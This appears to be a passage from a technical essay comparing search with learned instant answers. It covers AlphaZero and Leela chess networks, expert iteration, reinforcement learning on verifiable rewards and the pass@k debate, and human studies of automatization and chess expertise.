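This one-move comparison accounts for 215 of the 693 points for AlphaZero and 126 of the 566 for the older Leela. For the 2026 network it is worth 92 points, with a margin of error of more than 35 points on each rating. Leela Chess Zero's *how well do lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) puts the usual advantage on chess puzzles at about 150 points. So comparing all the moves one step ahead provides between a fifth and a third of the benefit of a 400-simulation search, and looking further ahead provides the rest.

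That split is only approximate. The first two players use different outputs of the network, trained on different targets, so the value output may just be more accurate. The third player also runs the network about 20 times as often as the second, and some of its advantage may come from averaging.

The value-only player is an awkward case for anyone who thinks reasoning begins with comparison. It runs about 20 forward passes instead of one and picks the best move. It never looks past the first move, and it would take the poisoned pawn in the worked position. This player reasons if comparing candidates is enough, but it barely does if reasoning requires following consequences. On the second view, the boundary falls somewhere between 20 and 400 forward passes, and there is no obvious number at which to draw it.

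### Trading training for search

A better network can make up for less search. AlphaZero did not lose any of the 100 games in its 2017 match against Stockfish, even though Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, nearly 900 times as many as AlphaZero. The 2026 Leela network, playing its first choice with no search, is within 100 rating points of the original AlphaZero with 400 simulations.

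Search can also make up for a weaker network. Monroe and colleagues compared their new Leela network with an older one of about the same size. The new network was 278 points stronger when both played by policy alone, but its lead fell to a little over 100 points with search in the full engine. Search apparently closed more than half of the gap, although draws between strong engines probably exaggerate the effect.

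Jones (2021) measured this exchange systematically, using the board game Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped board of hexagons, and each tries to connect one pair of opposite sides. Hex has no draws and can be played on a board of any size, including small ones that take little computation to study. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, using different amounts of computation, and then tested them with search trees of 1 to 512 nodes, where a node is one position that the network evaluates. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reuses some of the data, notes that training always used 64-node searches, so differences in results between tree sizes come from the search during play.

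Jones found that a player trained with ten times as much compute could use about one-fifteenth as much search compute with no loss of strength. This trade-off held down to a single-node tree, which involves no search. At that rate, doubling search compute improves strength about as much as multiplying training compute by 1.8, and matching a 512-node search without searching would take about 200 times as much training compute.

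As with any amortization, replacing search with training saves compute overall only if the program plays enough moves. Suppose that training took as much compute as searching for a million moves. Ten times the training adds the equivalent of nine million moves of search and saves fourteen fifteenths of the search on each later move, so the savings exceed the extra training after about 9.6 million moves.

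The near-even rate at which search computation can replace training computation surprised Jones at first, because choosing a single move takes far less computation than training. Jones's explanation is that search has to improve the answer to only one question, while training has to improve the answers to every question that might come up. This is the same contrast as between direct and amortized optimization, and the rate measures the trade-off between them.

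It isn't clear how far the rate at which training compute can replace search in Hex holds for other games. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also rises predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but that result doesn't cover search. In chess, Braun's ratings show that each tenfold increase in search adds less playing strength than the one before.

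### What the exchange rate implies

Jones's result seems to count against a sharp line between recall and reasoning, because things that differ in kind don't usually trade off at a steady rate. If a designer can keep replacing a little search with a little more training, without weakening the player, until no search is left, then no step looks like the one where reasoning stops.

But the same score does not imply the same process. A house can stay at 20 degrees with thick walls and a small boiler or with thin walls and a large one. Its owner can trade insulation against fuel over a wide range, but insulating a house and burning fuel are still different processes. The comparison is fairly close, since the owner installs insulation once and burns fuel every winter, much as a developer trains a network once and runs search at every move.

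Two players can also score almost the same on one measure and differ on another. On a set of 10,000 chess puzzles, Ruoss and colleagues' largest network solved 95.4% and AlphaZero with 400 simulations solved 95.6%. In the tournament, AlphaZero was 171 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to an expected score of about 73%. Jones's exchange rate is based on only one such measure, the results of games.

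This doesn't prove that the processes differ, however, because a difference in training can also produce a different pattern of successes and failures. Miłosz and colleagues trained one copy of a Leela network further on puzzles alone. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. Both versions answered in one forward pass, without search.

In AlphaZero's method, generating the training games uses by far the most compute, and the program chooses each move in those games by search. More training therefore mostly means more search, done earlier and on other positions. The trade-off Jones measured is closer to one between past and present search than to one between search and something else. That makes its smoothness less surprising, and it leaves open whether the trained network still does anything like searching when given a new position.

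The exchange is also possible only while someone is still designing the program. After training, the policy network chooses its move in a hard position with one forward pass, however much time remains on the clock. A program that searches can use that time, as Braun's did when it gained almost 1,600 points with the same weights.

Without search, the original Leela chess network solves fewer problems as they get deeper. Miłosz and colleagues tested it on positions where one side can force checkmate, and counted a position as solved only if every move kept the mate on course. The network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 98.8% of mates in two, 92.6% in three, 77.2% in four and 58.0% in five. Longer solutions give more chances for error, but the first move also appears to get harder to find. If the position after a correct first move in a mate in five is as hard as a typical mate in four, the network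 finds that first move only about 75% of the time, compared with 99.9% for a mate in one.

A short search would also miss some deep mates, so the decline alone doesn't distinguish the two processes. But with more time, a search can find those mates, because it can keep extending the line until the rules confirm them. Even so, 58% is high for a system that supposedly looks only at the current board. Monroe and colleagues cite evidence of learned planning inside one of Leela's networks. If that network does plan, the policy-only ratings already include some look-ahead, and the gap between the columns understates how much the program's strength depends on look-ahead.

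## How the results of search are trained into an instant answer

After a search, AlphaZero's visit counts are usually a better guide to a position than its network's initial probabilities. Training keeps that improvement by teaching the network to output each move's share of the visits directly. In the worked position, the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and ten simulations visited them 3, 7 and 0 times, so the training target is 0.30, 0.70 and 0. A network that learns this target will choose B without repeating the search.

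### Expert iteration

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, called this loop expert iteration. The expert is a slow tree search, and the apprentice is a network that imitates it. Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games to produce a varied set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position and records each move's share of the visits.
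3. Training adjusts the apprentice's weights to bring its probabilities close to those shares.
4. The new apprentice replaces the old one inside the search, which makes the next expert stronger.

The developers of AlphaGo Zero arrived at the same loop independently, and AlphaZero inherited it. In step 3, training lowers the quantity

loss = −Σ (n(a)/N) · log P(a)

where n(a)/N is the share of visits to move a and P(a) is the network's probability for it. In the worked position the loss starts at 1.08, and it reaches its minimum of 0.61 when the network outputs exactly 0.30, 0.70 and 0.

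Suppose training gets that far and the program searches the position again with the same values as before. B gets the first seven simulations, A gets the eighth, and B gets the last two. The next target is 0.10, 0.90 and 0, so the network puts more probability on B with each round.

Move C now has a probability of zero, so its score stays at zero and the search will never try it, even if it leads to a forced win. AlphaGo Zero guards against this by mixing random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search. Anthony and colleagues instead used a selection formula that tries every move from the current position at least once.

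They tested both halves of the loop on 9×9 Hex. First they trained a network to imitate a plain tree search, which used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. One version learned only which move the search chose, and another learned the visit shares, meaning the fraction of simulations that went to each move. Each version failed to predict the chosen move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, since this training penalizes the network less for confusing two moves that the search found almost equally good. After training on more positions, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had imitated. One forward pass then played about as well as 10,000 simulations of this fairly weak search.

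The network also improved the search. Tree search guided by the network won 97% of its games against plain tree search. Plain tree search with twice as many simulations won only 56% against the original version. As the full loop continued, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat earlier experts that used it.

The loop can start without a strong player. AlphaZero began with random play and, as Silver and colleagues report, reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours. The new information comes from the rules of the game. The search uses them to find better moves in particular positions, and the network generalizes from those positions to others.

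### Tree search as a cautious improvement

AlphaZero's formula for choosing which move to visit was a hand-made heuristic. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Write q(a) for the average value the search has found for move a, P for the network's probabilities, and y for any new set of probabilities over the moves. The visit shares come close to the y that maximizes

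Σ q(a) · y(a) − λ · KL(P, y)

The first term is the expected value of a move drawn from y. The second penalizes moving away from P, the network's original probabilities. The penalty is KL(P, y) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a)/y(a)), which is zero when y equals P and grows as they separate. Its weight is λ = c√N / (N + k), where k is the number of legal moves, so it shrinks as the search goes on. After a short search, y is therefore still close to P, but after a long one it depends mostly on the values the search has found.

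The exact solution is

y(a) = λ · P(a) / (α − q(a))

where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. In the worked position, after ten simulations, λ is about 0.24 and α about 0.69. The solution is 0.29 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.02 for C, very close to the visit shares of 0.30, 0.70 and 0.

The exact solution gives C a small probability, while the visit shares give it zero because ten simulations were too few for the search to try it. This difference matters for training. Grill and colleagues built a version of AlphaZero that uses the exact solution, and it outperformed the original, particularly when the search was short.

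Many learning methods that never build a tree also improve a policy by moving it towards actions with higher values while penalizing large changes. In AlphaZero, the tree's distinctive contribution is better values, which the program then turns into a new policy through a routine reinforcement learning step.

### Distilling Stockfish

Ruoss and colleagues' chess experiment is like a single round of this loop, with Stockfish as the fixed expert. They took about 530 million positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess and had Stockfish evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion move values, each an estimated chance of winning. They then trained transformers to predict which of 128 equal bands a move's value falls into.

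The largest network, with 270 million parameters, is the one rated 2895 in Lichess blitz games against people. The table compares the networks with their teacher (the oracle) and with the same engine given 1.5 seconds for the whole board.

| Player | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Network, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Network, 136 million parameters | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Network, 270 million parameters | 2299 | 95.4% |
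| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move (the oracle) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 seconds per board | 2935 | 100.0% |

Memorized positions cannot explain these results. Only 1.33% of the 10,000 puzzle positions appear in the training data, and the largest network solved more than 9,400 of the others. A puzzle counts as solved only if every move matches the solution. The overlap is larger for positions from ordinary games, at 14.7%, but most of the overlapping positions are from the first few moves.

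The network is also too small to store its training answers without finding regularities in them. Writing down 15.3 billion values at 7 bits each, enough to identify one of 128 bands, takes about 107 billion bits. The network's parameters, at 32 bits each, hold fewer than 9 billion.

The network still trails its oracle by 412 Elo points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 9%. Part of this gap has causes other than the lack of search. The network receives only the current board, so it cannot detect when a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. A forced mate in three and a forced mate in five both count as a 100% chance of winning, so the network sometimes switches between winning plans without finishing the game. In the network's games against people and bots, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm the win and choose the move when the top five moves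 all looked completely winning, so the rating of 2895 includes a little help from search.

But missing game history can't explain why the network failed 460 of the puzzles and the oracle failed only 20. Some of those failures may be alternative mates that don't match the listed solution, but in other positions Stockfish probably calculates something the network hasn't learned. The loss may not be permanent. The networks improved with size, and Leela's newest network, trained by self-play, is already somewhat stronger without search. Still, none of these networks is as strong as the 50-millisecond oracle, and Stockfish gains another 224 points when it has more time for each board.

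### Moving the test into the generator

Language models can be trained in a similar way. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model writes several answers to a problem and a verifier marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A common method gives each right answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer a reward of 0, then scores each answer by its reward minus the average for that problem. If one answer in eight is right, it scores +7/8 and the other seven score −1/8. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

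Most of the testing therefore happens during training, and the trained model tends to write answers that would pass. Only the choice among solutions becomes instant, since writing one may still take a long chain of thought and thousands of forward passes.

Designers often add a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the base model, the model as it was before this training. As Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, the best balance between the reward r and this penalty has a simple form:

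π*(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β)

After training, the probability of each answer y to question x is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows with its reward. Grill and colleagues found nearly the same rule in tree search, but with the distance between the two policies measured in the opposite direction. Setting β to the λ of the worked position gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.26, 0.73 and 0.01.

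If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, training multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(1/β). In the alternative, best-of-n sampling, the base model generates n answers and the verifier selects one. Its success rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the base model's success rate on one attempt. For p = 5% and n = 32, this is 81%.

For one unchecked sample from the trained model to succeed as often as 32 checked samples from the original, the odds of success must rise from 0.053 to 4.16, a factor of 79. Training with β at about 0.23 produces this increase, since exp(1/β) is then 79. The match holds only at a base rate of 5%, as the table shows for the same β.

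| Base success rate | 32 checked samples | One sample after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 28% | 44% |
| 5% | 81% | 81% |
| 30% | over 99.9% | 97% |

Neither method helps when the base rate is zero, because there is no correct answer to select or reinforce. The formula also describes an ideal result, since it assumes that the network can represent any distribution and that training reaches the best one. Many experiments leave out the penalty, and then the outcome depends on which answers the model happened to sample and when training stopped.

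### When the right answer is rare

Under the formula, a small enough β would also raise a success rate of one in a million to 81%, while a rate of zero would stay at zero. In practice, training can't raise the rate until a success has been sampled. With eight samples per problem, a run would produce, on average, fewer than one success in 100,000 problems.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many successes a run needs in a small puzzle world. A key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, the hammer is more likely to work. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on millions of games so they could control how often each model had seen a player switch to the hammer. They then applied reinforcement learning.

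Across 400 runs, whether a run learned to switch was predicted by the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt used the hammer and won. A run had an even chance of learning with about 35 such groups, a 10% chance with 10, and a 90% chance with 80. When the switch made up at most 1 in 232 decisions in the training games, all 90 runs failed, and reinforcement learning made the switch even rarer. But with four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs at the 1-in-232 level succeeded. The threshold of 35 is specific to this puzzle world and changes with the training recipe.

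The same experiment shows where the formula stops applying. The puzzle world had nine rules like the one about the chest, and a run usually learned to switch tools for all of them or none. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules, yet its probability of switching for that rule rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned from the other rules to try another tool after failures. The formula treats every question separately, but a network uses the same weights for all of them, so success on some questions can teach it an answer it never tried on another.

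### Sharpening

A model can even improve by using itself as the verifier. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening, or training a model to more often produce the answers it already scores highly. Self-training cannot add information about the world, so the gain must come from making information the model already has easier to reach.

A model can assign an answer a high probability and still not produce it. Suppose a model begins its answer with step A 60% of the time and step B 40% of the time. After A there are ten equally likely ways to continue, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A model that always takes the most likely next step starts with A and misses the most probable answer.

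Computing the probability of a complete answer is easy, but finding the most likely one may require searching a huge number of answers. Huang and colleagues show that this problem is NP-hard in the worst case, so it has no efficient solution unless every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. A practical approximation is to sample many answers and keep the most likely. With 50 samples, this was often more accurate on reasoning tasks than always taking the most likely next step. They then trained models on the selected answers, and the models kept much of the improvement without repeated sampling.

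If the reward in the formula is the logarithm of the base model's own probability, the trained distribution is proportional to π_base raised to the power 1 + 1/β. With β = 0.5, training changes answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05. This sharpening helps only if the most likely answer tends to be right, because when that answer is wrong, the model gives it more often.

The simplest form of the method also requires good answers to be probable enough under the base model to appear in samples. Huang and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can avoid this requirement in their setting, where the learner can score even answers it rarely samples.

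### Whether training adds solutions

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new solutions or only makes solutions they could already produce more likely. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed testing this by giving a trained model and its base model many attempts at each problem. If training adds solutions, the trained model should still solve more problems.

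In mathematics, programming and questions about images, the trained models scored higher at pass@1, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart at k = 128. In another experiment, training raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256.

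Two imaginary problems show how both can happen at once. The base model solves one 30% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Training raises the first to 90% and pushes the second to zero. Average pass@1 rises from 15.5% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from 96% to 50%, because 256 attempts were usually enough to solve the second problem before training. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that real losses occur mainly on such problems, where correct answers are rare but within reach. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

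Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score at large k, so Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest school maths problems it had solved. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one solution had a valid chain of thought. The researchers also found that distillation from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve. This fits the idea that a teacher's worked solutions can introduce methods the base model lacks, whereas the base model's own samples contain only what it can already write.

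A smaller test in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gave a similar result. After training, the model solved 29 school maths problems that the base model had got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer. The base model solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each, so for those problems training had replaced a search over at most 64 samples.

#### The replies

One reply is that the training was too short. ProRL (2025), as summarized in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), argued that prolonged reinforcement learning lets a model solve some problems that the base model can't solve even with extensive sampling. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) repeats the complaint that experiments often stop after a few hundred steps.

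Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute this collapse in diversity to the choice of training problems instead. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it within 256. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it still narrows the range of answers. In their experiment, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 on two benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

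Although the total fell, Chen and colleagues found that ordinary training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A larger number of problems that the base model could solve became unsolved. When they trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. In their setup, the model can still learn when every attempt fails, because training makes the wrong answers less likely and so shifts probability to answers the model has not yet tried.

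However, the base model may still be able to solve a problem it failed 256 times. If its true success rate is 0.1%, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that training can raise very low success rates, but not that any of them started at zero.

The results of reinforcement learning also depend on the model it starts from. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports gains in both pass@1 and pass@32 when reinforcement learning began directly from a partly trained model. Usually the model is first trained on correct solutions to the same questions, which may leave less for the model to discover during reinforcement learning.

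#### A theorem and some controlled tests

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) tried to settle the dispute with a theorem. In the theorem, the model chooses among a fixed set of strategies, and training changes how often it uses each one. If each strategy is the only way to solve some of the problems, any change that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem harder for the model, because using one strategy more often means using another less often.

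The theorem assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot show whether training creates new ones. Its conclusion also fails if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, since the model can then switch to it without doing worse on any problem. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that changing the mix of existing strategies can widen or narrow the range of solved problems, so a wider range wouldn't prove that a new strategy had appeared.

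Controlled tests give a better idea of what counts as new. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes work by Yuan and colleagues in which a model learned functions f and g separately, without examples of f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught it to combine them, and the skill transferred to new settings. In Qu's own experiments with three small language models, models that could carry out every separate step sometimes gained nothing from reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution to reward. Once they were given a modest number of worked combinations, reinforcement learning produced large gains. A sufficiently dense and correct reward can also teach behaviour that the base model almost never shows, according to *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026).

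It makes more sense to judge whether a solution is new by how many samples the base model would need to produce it than by whether it could produce it at all. Almost nothing is new by the second standard. A player who picks chess moves at random could in principle play a perfect 40-move game, with a probability of about one in 10⁵⁹, so even AlphaZero would have learned nothing new during its training. If the base model would need 64 samples, training has saved a short search, but if it would need many millions, the solution is new for every practical purpose, even though training only changed probabilities. Yue and colleagues' results suggest that short training runs mostly save short searches, while AlphaZero shows how far repeated rounds can go when the verifier is reliable and every move has some chance of being tried.

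### What one pass cannot absorb

This kind of training may fail on some problems, no matter how many solved examples are available, because working out the answer takes more successive steps than the network has layers.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups n times and asks for the final order. The obvious method is to track the order through all n rearrangements. A faster method is to merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, all at the same time, and repeat until one is left. This reduces 1,024 rearrangements to 512, then 256, and finally to one after ten rounds. Each doubling of n adds one round, so the number of rounds grows slowly but without limit.

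The five-cup problem is one of the hardest in NC¹, the class of problems that simple circuits can solve in a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the input length. By the theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal described earlier, a single pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, where the number of layers stays fixed as the input grows. If TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as nearly all complexity theorists believe, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the five-cup problem for every n in one pass. A fixed depth is enough for four cups or fewer, because the possible rearrangements have a simpler algebraic structure.

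Other problems have no known shortcut like merging in pairs. One example is computing the output of a large logic circuit in which each gate depends on earlier ones. This problem is P-complete, which means a fast parallel method for it would give one for every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, and few theorists expect such a method to exist.

Besides the unproved separations between classes, these results assume that the network's numbers have limited precision, that its size grows at most polynomially with the input, and that it has to be right on every input of every length. The theorem doesn't apply to a network that is allowed occasional mistakes. The limit can also be generous. If each layer could do one round of merging in pairs, 16 layers would be enough to combine 65,536 rearrangements.

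The theorem does not apply to ordinary chess either, because the board has a fixed size. If the board and the number of pieces can grow, deciding who wins provably takes exponential time under the usual formal version of the game. No efficient procedure for building single-pass networks could then solve every board size, but neither could a search with a realistic time limit.

Ruoss and colleagues compared networks of different depths with the same number of parameters. Puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Depth helped up to a point, as one would expect if evaluating a move takes several successive steps. But the deeper networks were also narrower, and the dip at 4 layers suggests that differences in how well training worked also affected the results.

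When a problem has no shortcut, a network can still learn rules of thumb that are usually right and the answers to common cases. To solve the remaining cases reliably, it has to learn the procedure and carry it out over many passes, for instance in a chain of thought.

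## How people turn worked-out answers into remembered ones

Children first add small numbers by counting, and after enough practice they remember that 5 + 3 is 8. Psychologists were measuring this shift nearly thirty years before researchers began using expert iteration to train networks on the results of search.

### A race between counting and memory

Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed that beginners start with a general procedure, such as counting, that works on any problem of the right type. Each time they solve a problem, they store a separate memory of that encounter, including the answer. When the problem comes up again, the procedure and the retrieval of each stored memory race, and whichever finishes first supplies the response. The procedure never gets faster. People answer from memory more often with practice because each encounter adds another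 memory, and only one has to be retrieved before the procedure finishes.

The race also predicts how practice speeds people up. With N stored encounters, retrieval takes as long as the fastest of N random times. A second runner often improves on the first, but a hundredth seldom beats the best of the other 99. Logan proved that, for a broad class of distributions, the average time then follows a power function:

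T(N) = a + b · N^(−c)

Here a is the shortest response time that practice can reach, b is the most time that practice can save, and c is the rate of learning. The theory also predicts that the spread of response times shrinks with the same exponent c, which no rival theory predicted.

Logan tested this with alphabet arithmetic. Participants judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true, usually by counting through the alphabet at 400 to 500 milliseconds a step. They practised 80 equations built from ten letters, 72 times each, over 12 sessions. For true equations that added 2, the fitted curve has a = 384 milliseconds, b = 2,052 and c = 0.317. This gives response times of about 2.4 seconds on the first attempt, 1.4 on the tenth and 0.9 on the last.

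By the end of training, adding 5 took hardly any longer than adding 2, so participants had apparently stopped counting. In a thirteenth session they worked with the other half of the alphabet, and each extra step again added about 400 milliseconds. They had learned particular answers without getting much better at counting.

The curve fitted poorly for equations that added 5. These were the hardest, and several participants said they had memorized them on purpose. Logan, who tried the task as a pilot subject, remembered G + 5 = L by associating it with his own name. So people deliberately memorize some answers, rather than always waiting for practice to make recall faster than working them out.

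This is recall in the strictest sense, and it resembles a lookup table more than a trained network. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network solved thousands of puzzles not in its training data, whereas Logan's participants went back to counting as soon as the letters changed.

### Reused answers carry their errors along

Outside the laboratory, people seldom face exactly the same question twice. Gershman and Goodman therefore tested whether people reuse an answer as one step in answering a different question. Their participants read about a general with two officers, one of whom had two subordinates. The enemy was trying to bribe them all. The general would defect with probability 0.5, and everyone else with probability 0.7 if their superior defected and 0.3 if not.

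One question asked whether an officer had defected, given what the two subordinates did. A harder one asked about the general, given what the same two subordinates and the other officer did. If both subordinates and the other officer defected, the correct probabilities are 0.84 for the first officer and 0.80 for the general. Someone who answers 0.60 for the first officer, and reuses that figure in an otherwise perfect calculation, will answer 0.73 for the general. Someone who starts afresh has no reason to repeat the earlier error. If people reuse their answers, each person's mistakes on the easier question should therefore show up in the harder one, but only if the easier question came first.

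Gershman and Goodman found this pattern among 146 people, half of whom got the easier question first. In that group, the answers predicted from each person's earlier response correlated with the actual answers at 0.28, compared with −0.11 in the other group, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither group showed a correlation on a control question that had the same structure but no earlier question to supply its intermediate step. In a second experiment, with 103 people in the analysis, those who had already answered the easier question also had a larger speed advantage on the harder question relative to the control. The effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in answers.

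Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2017) went further in *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* by inducing the errors. They asked 84 people to imagine a friend looking at a photo that contained, say, a table, and to estimate how likely it was that the photo also contained an object beginning with C. Some people were asked only that. Others were asked about "a chair, a computer, a curtain" or any other object beginning with C, and others about a cannon, a cow, a canoe or any other such object. All three versions ask the same thing, but the typical examples raised people's estimates and the odd ones lowered them.

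Dasgupta and colleagues explain this by supposing that people think of possibilities one after another, starting from the examples, and stop early. Someone who starts from a canoe soon moves on to things that don't begin with C, and concludes that objects beginning with C are rare.

Everyone then estimated the chance of an object beginning with C or R, this time without examples. People who had read about the canoe still gave lower estimates. Reuse of their first answer can explain this, whereas the wording of the second question can't, because it was the same for everyone. Suppose a person would normally say 40% for C and 20% for R, and adds them to get 60%. If reading about the canoe has lowered their estimate for C to 25%, the total will be 45%. The typical examples had no reliable effect on the second answer in this experiment, but both distortions carried over in a follow-up with 80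 people.

The follow-up also included second questions that shared no letter with the first, such as T or R after C. The distortions did not reliably carry over to these questions, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.15, compared with 0.41 when people could reuse the first answer. A general habit of giving similar numbers would have affected both kinds of question.

Participants in the follow-up also had to hold a string of digits in mind during one of the two questions, which presumably left them less capacity to think of possibilities. If people reuse the possibilities they thought of, distraction during the first question should weaken the carry-over, because they have fewer to reuse. If they keep only the final estimate, distraction should strengthen the carry-over, because a hasty estimate is more distorted. The carry-over was largest when the digits came with the first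 question. People therefore seem to have kept the estimate and not the possibilities behind it, although this conclusion depends on the sampling model being right.

### Recognition and search in chess players

A chess master can't store an answer for every position, so it is less obvious what a master gains from practice. One view is that masters mainly recognize good moves. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, tested this with blitz tournaments, in which each player has five minutes for the whole game and little time to search. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in players' overall ratings. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, studied the world champion Garry Kasparov, who often played several strong opponents at once. His results in those games corresponded to a rating of 2646, against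 2750 in ordinary play. Gobet and Simon considered this drop slight, but van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, reply that it would have moved him from first in the world to about tenth.

The 81% figure describes differences between players, not how well any of them plays. If every player's rating were exactly 300 points lower in blitz, the gaps between players would stay the same and blitz performance would account for 100% of the variance, even though slower thinking was worth 300 points to everyone.

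Direct measurements of move quality show that grandmasters play much worse when they have less time. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) compared 20 grandmasters in two tournaments, one with about three minutes per move and the other with 7.5 seconds, using a chess engine to judge how much each move gave away. The average loss per move rose from 0.20 to 0.38 of a pawn, and 18 of the 20 players did worse in the faster tournament. Van Harreveld and colleagues also found that rating differences predict results less well as games get faster. If strong players depended less on slow thinking than weak ones, a shortage of time should have increased their advantage.

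In the world championship games that Vidulich and Tsang analysed, however, moves made in under a minute generally weakened the player's position less than slower moves did, presumably because the players moved quickly when the position was easy. The pattern reversed just before move 40, when the clock forced them to hurry. Vidulich and Tsang also describe an experiment by Moxley and colleagues in which players thought aloud for five minutes. The stronger players chose the first move they had mentioned in 73% of easy positions but only 22% of hard ones. Even that first move may not have been immediate, since *Intuition in chess* points out that players typically spend a couple of minutes familiarising themselves with the position before they propose anything.

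Search itself also improves with practice. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied a simpler game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. They fitted a model to each person's moves. The model evaluates positions by the patterns of pieces on the board, searches ahead from the most promising ones, and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Over five sessions, the estimated planning depth of 30 players grew by about a quarter of a move per session. Their ratings rose by 90 points and, by the model's estimate, 36 of those points came from deeper planning and 46 from overlooking fewer patterns. Planning depth also grew among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. The researchers inferred depth from the model, but the result held up when they changed the model's details.

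Both sides can be right if recognition speeds up search. The better players were also better at reconstructing the relevant patterns from memory, and van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that sharper recognition lets a player evaluate more positions in the same time and so look further ahead. Fast and slow skill would then grow together, which would help explain why blitz results track ratings so closely. Expert iteration works similarly, since each improved network strengthens the next search.

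Unlike someone who has memorized the answers to all 80 equations in an alphabet arithmetic task and no longer needs to count, a chess player always has more to calculate. A player who recognizes in a second what once took a minute to work out can use the rest of the minute to look further ahead. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, experts search much more in complex positions and rely mostly on recognition when the position is simple or time is short. This may be why some studies found that grandmasters searched less than weaker masters.

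### Habit and planning

Animal researchers draw a similar contrast between habit and planning. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and tests whether it still presses when no food arrives. Drummond and Niv (2020) relate the possible outcomes to two older theories. In Edward Tolman's theory, the rat knows that the lever leads to food, so it should press less. In Edward Thorndike's, training has tied the action to the situation, so the rat should keep pressing. Moderately trained rats press less, while heavily trained rats keep pressing.

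Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, gave an account based on reinforcement learning in which the brain has two controllers. In the simplest version, the habit controller stores a single value for pressing and adjusts it after each reward r:

Q(press) ← Q(press) + α · (r − Q(press))

where α is the learning rate. The planning controller stores a model of what leads to what, and computes the value when it is needed:

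Q(press) = Σ P(outcome | press) · (value of that outcome now)

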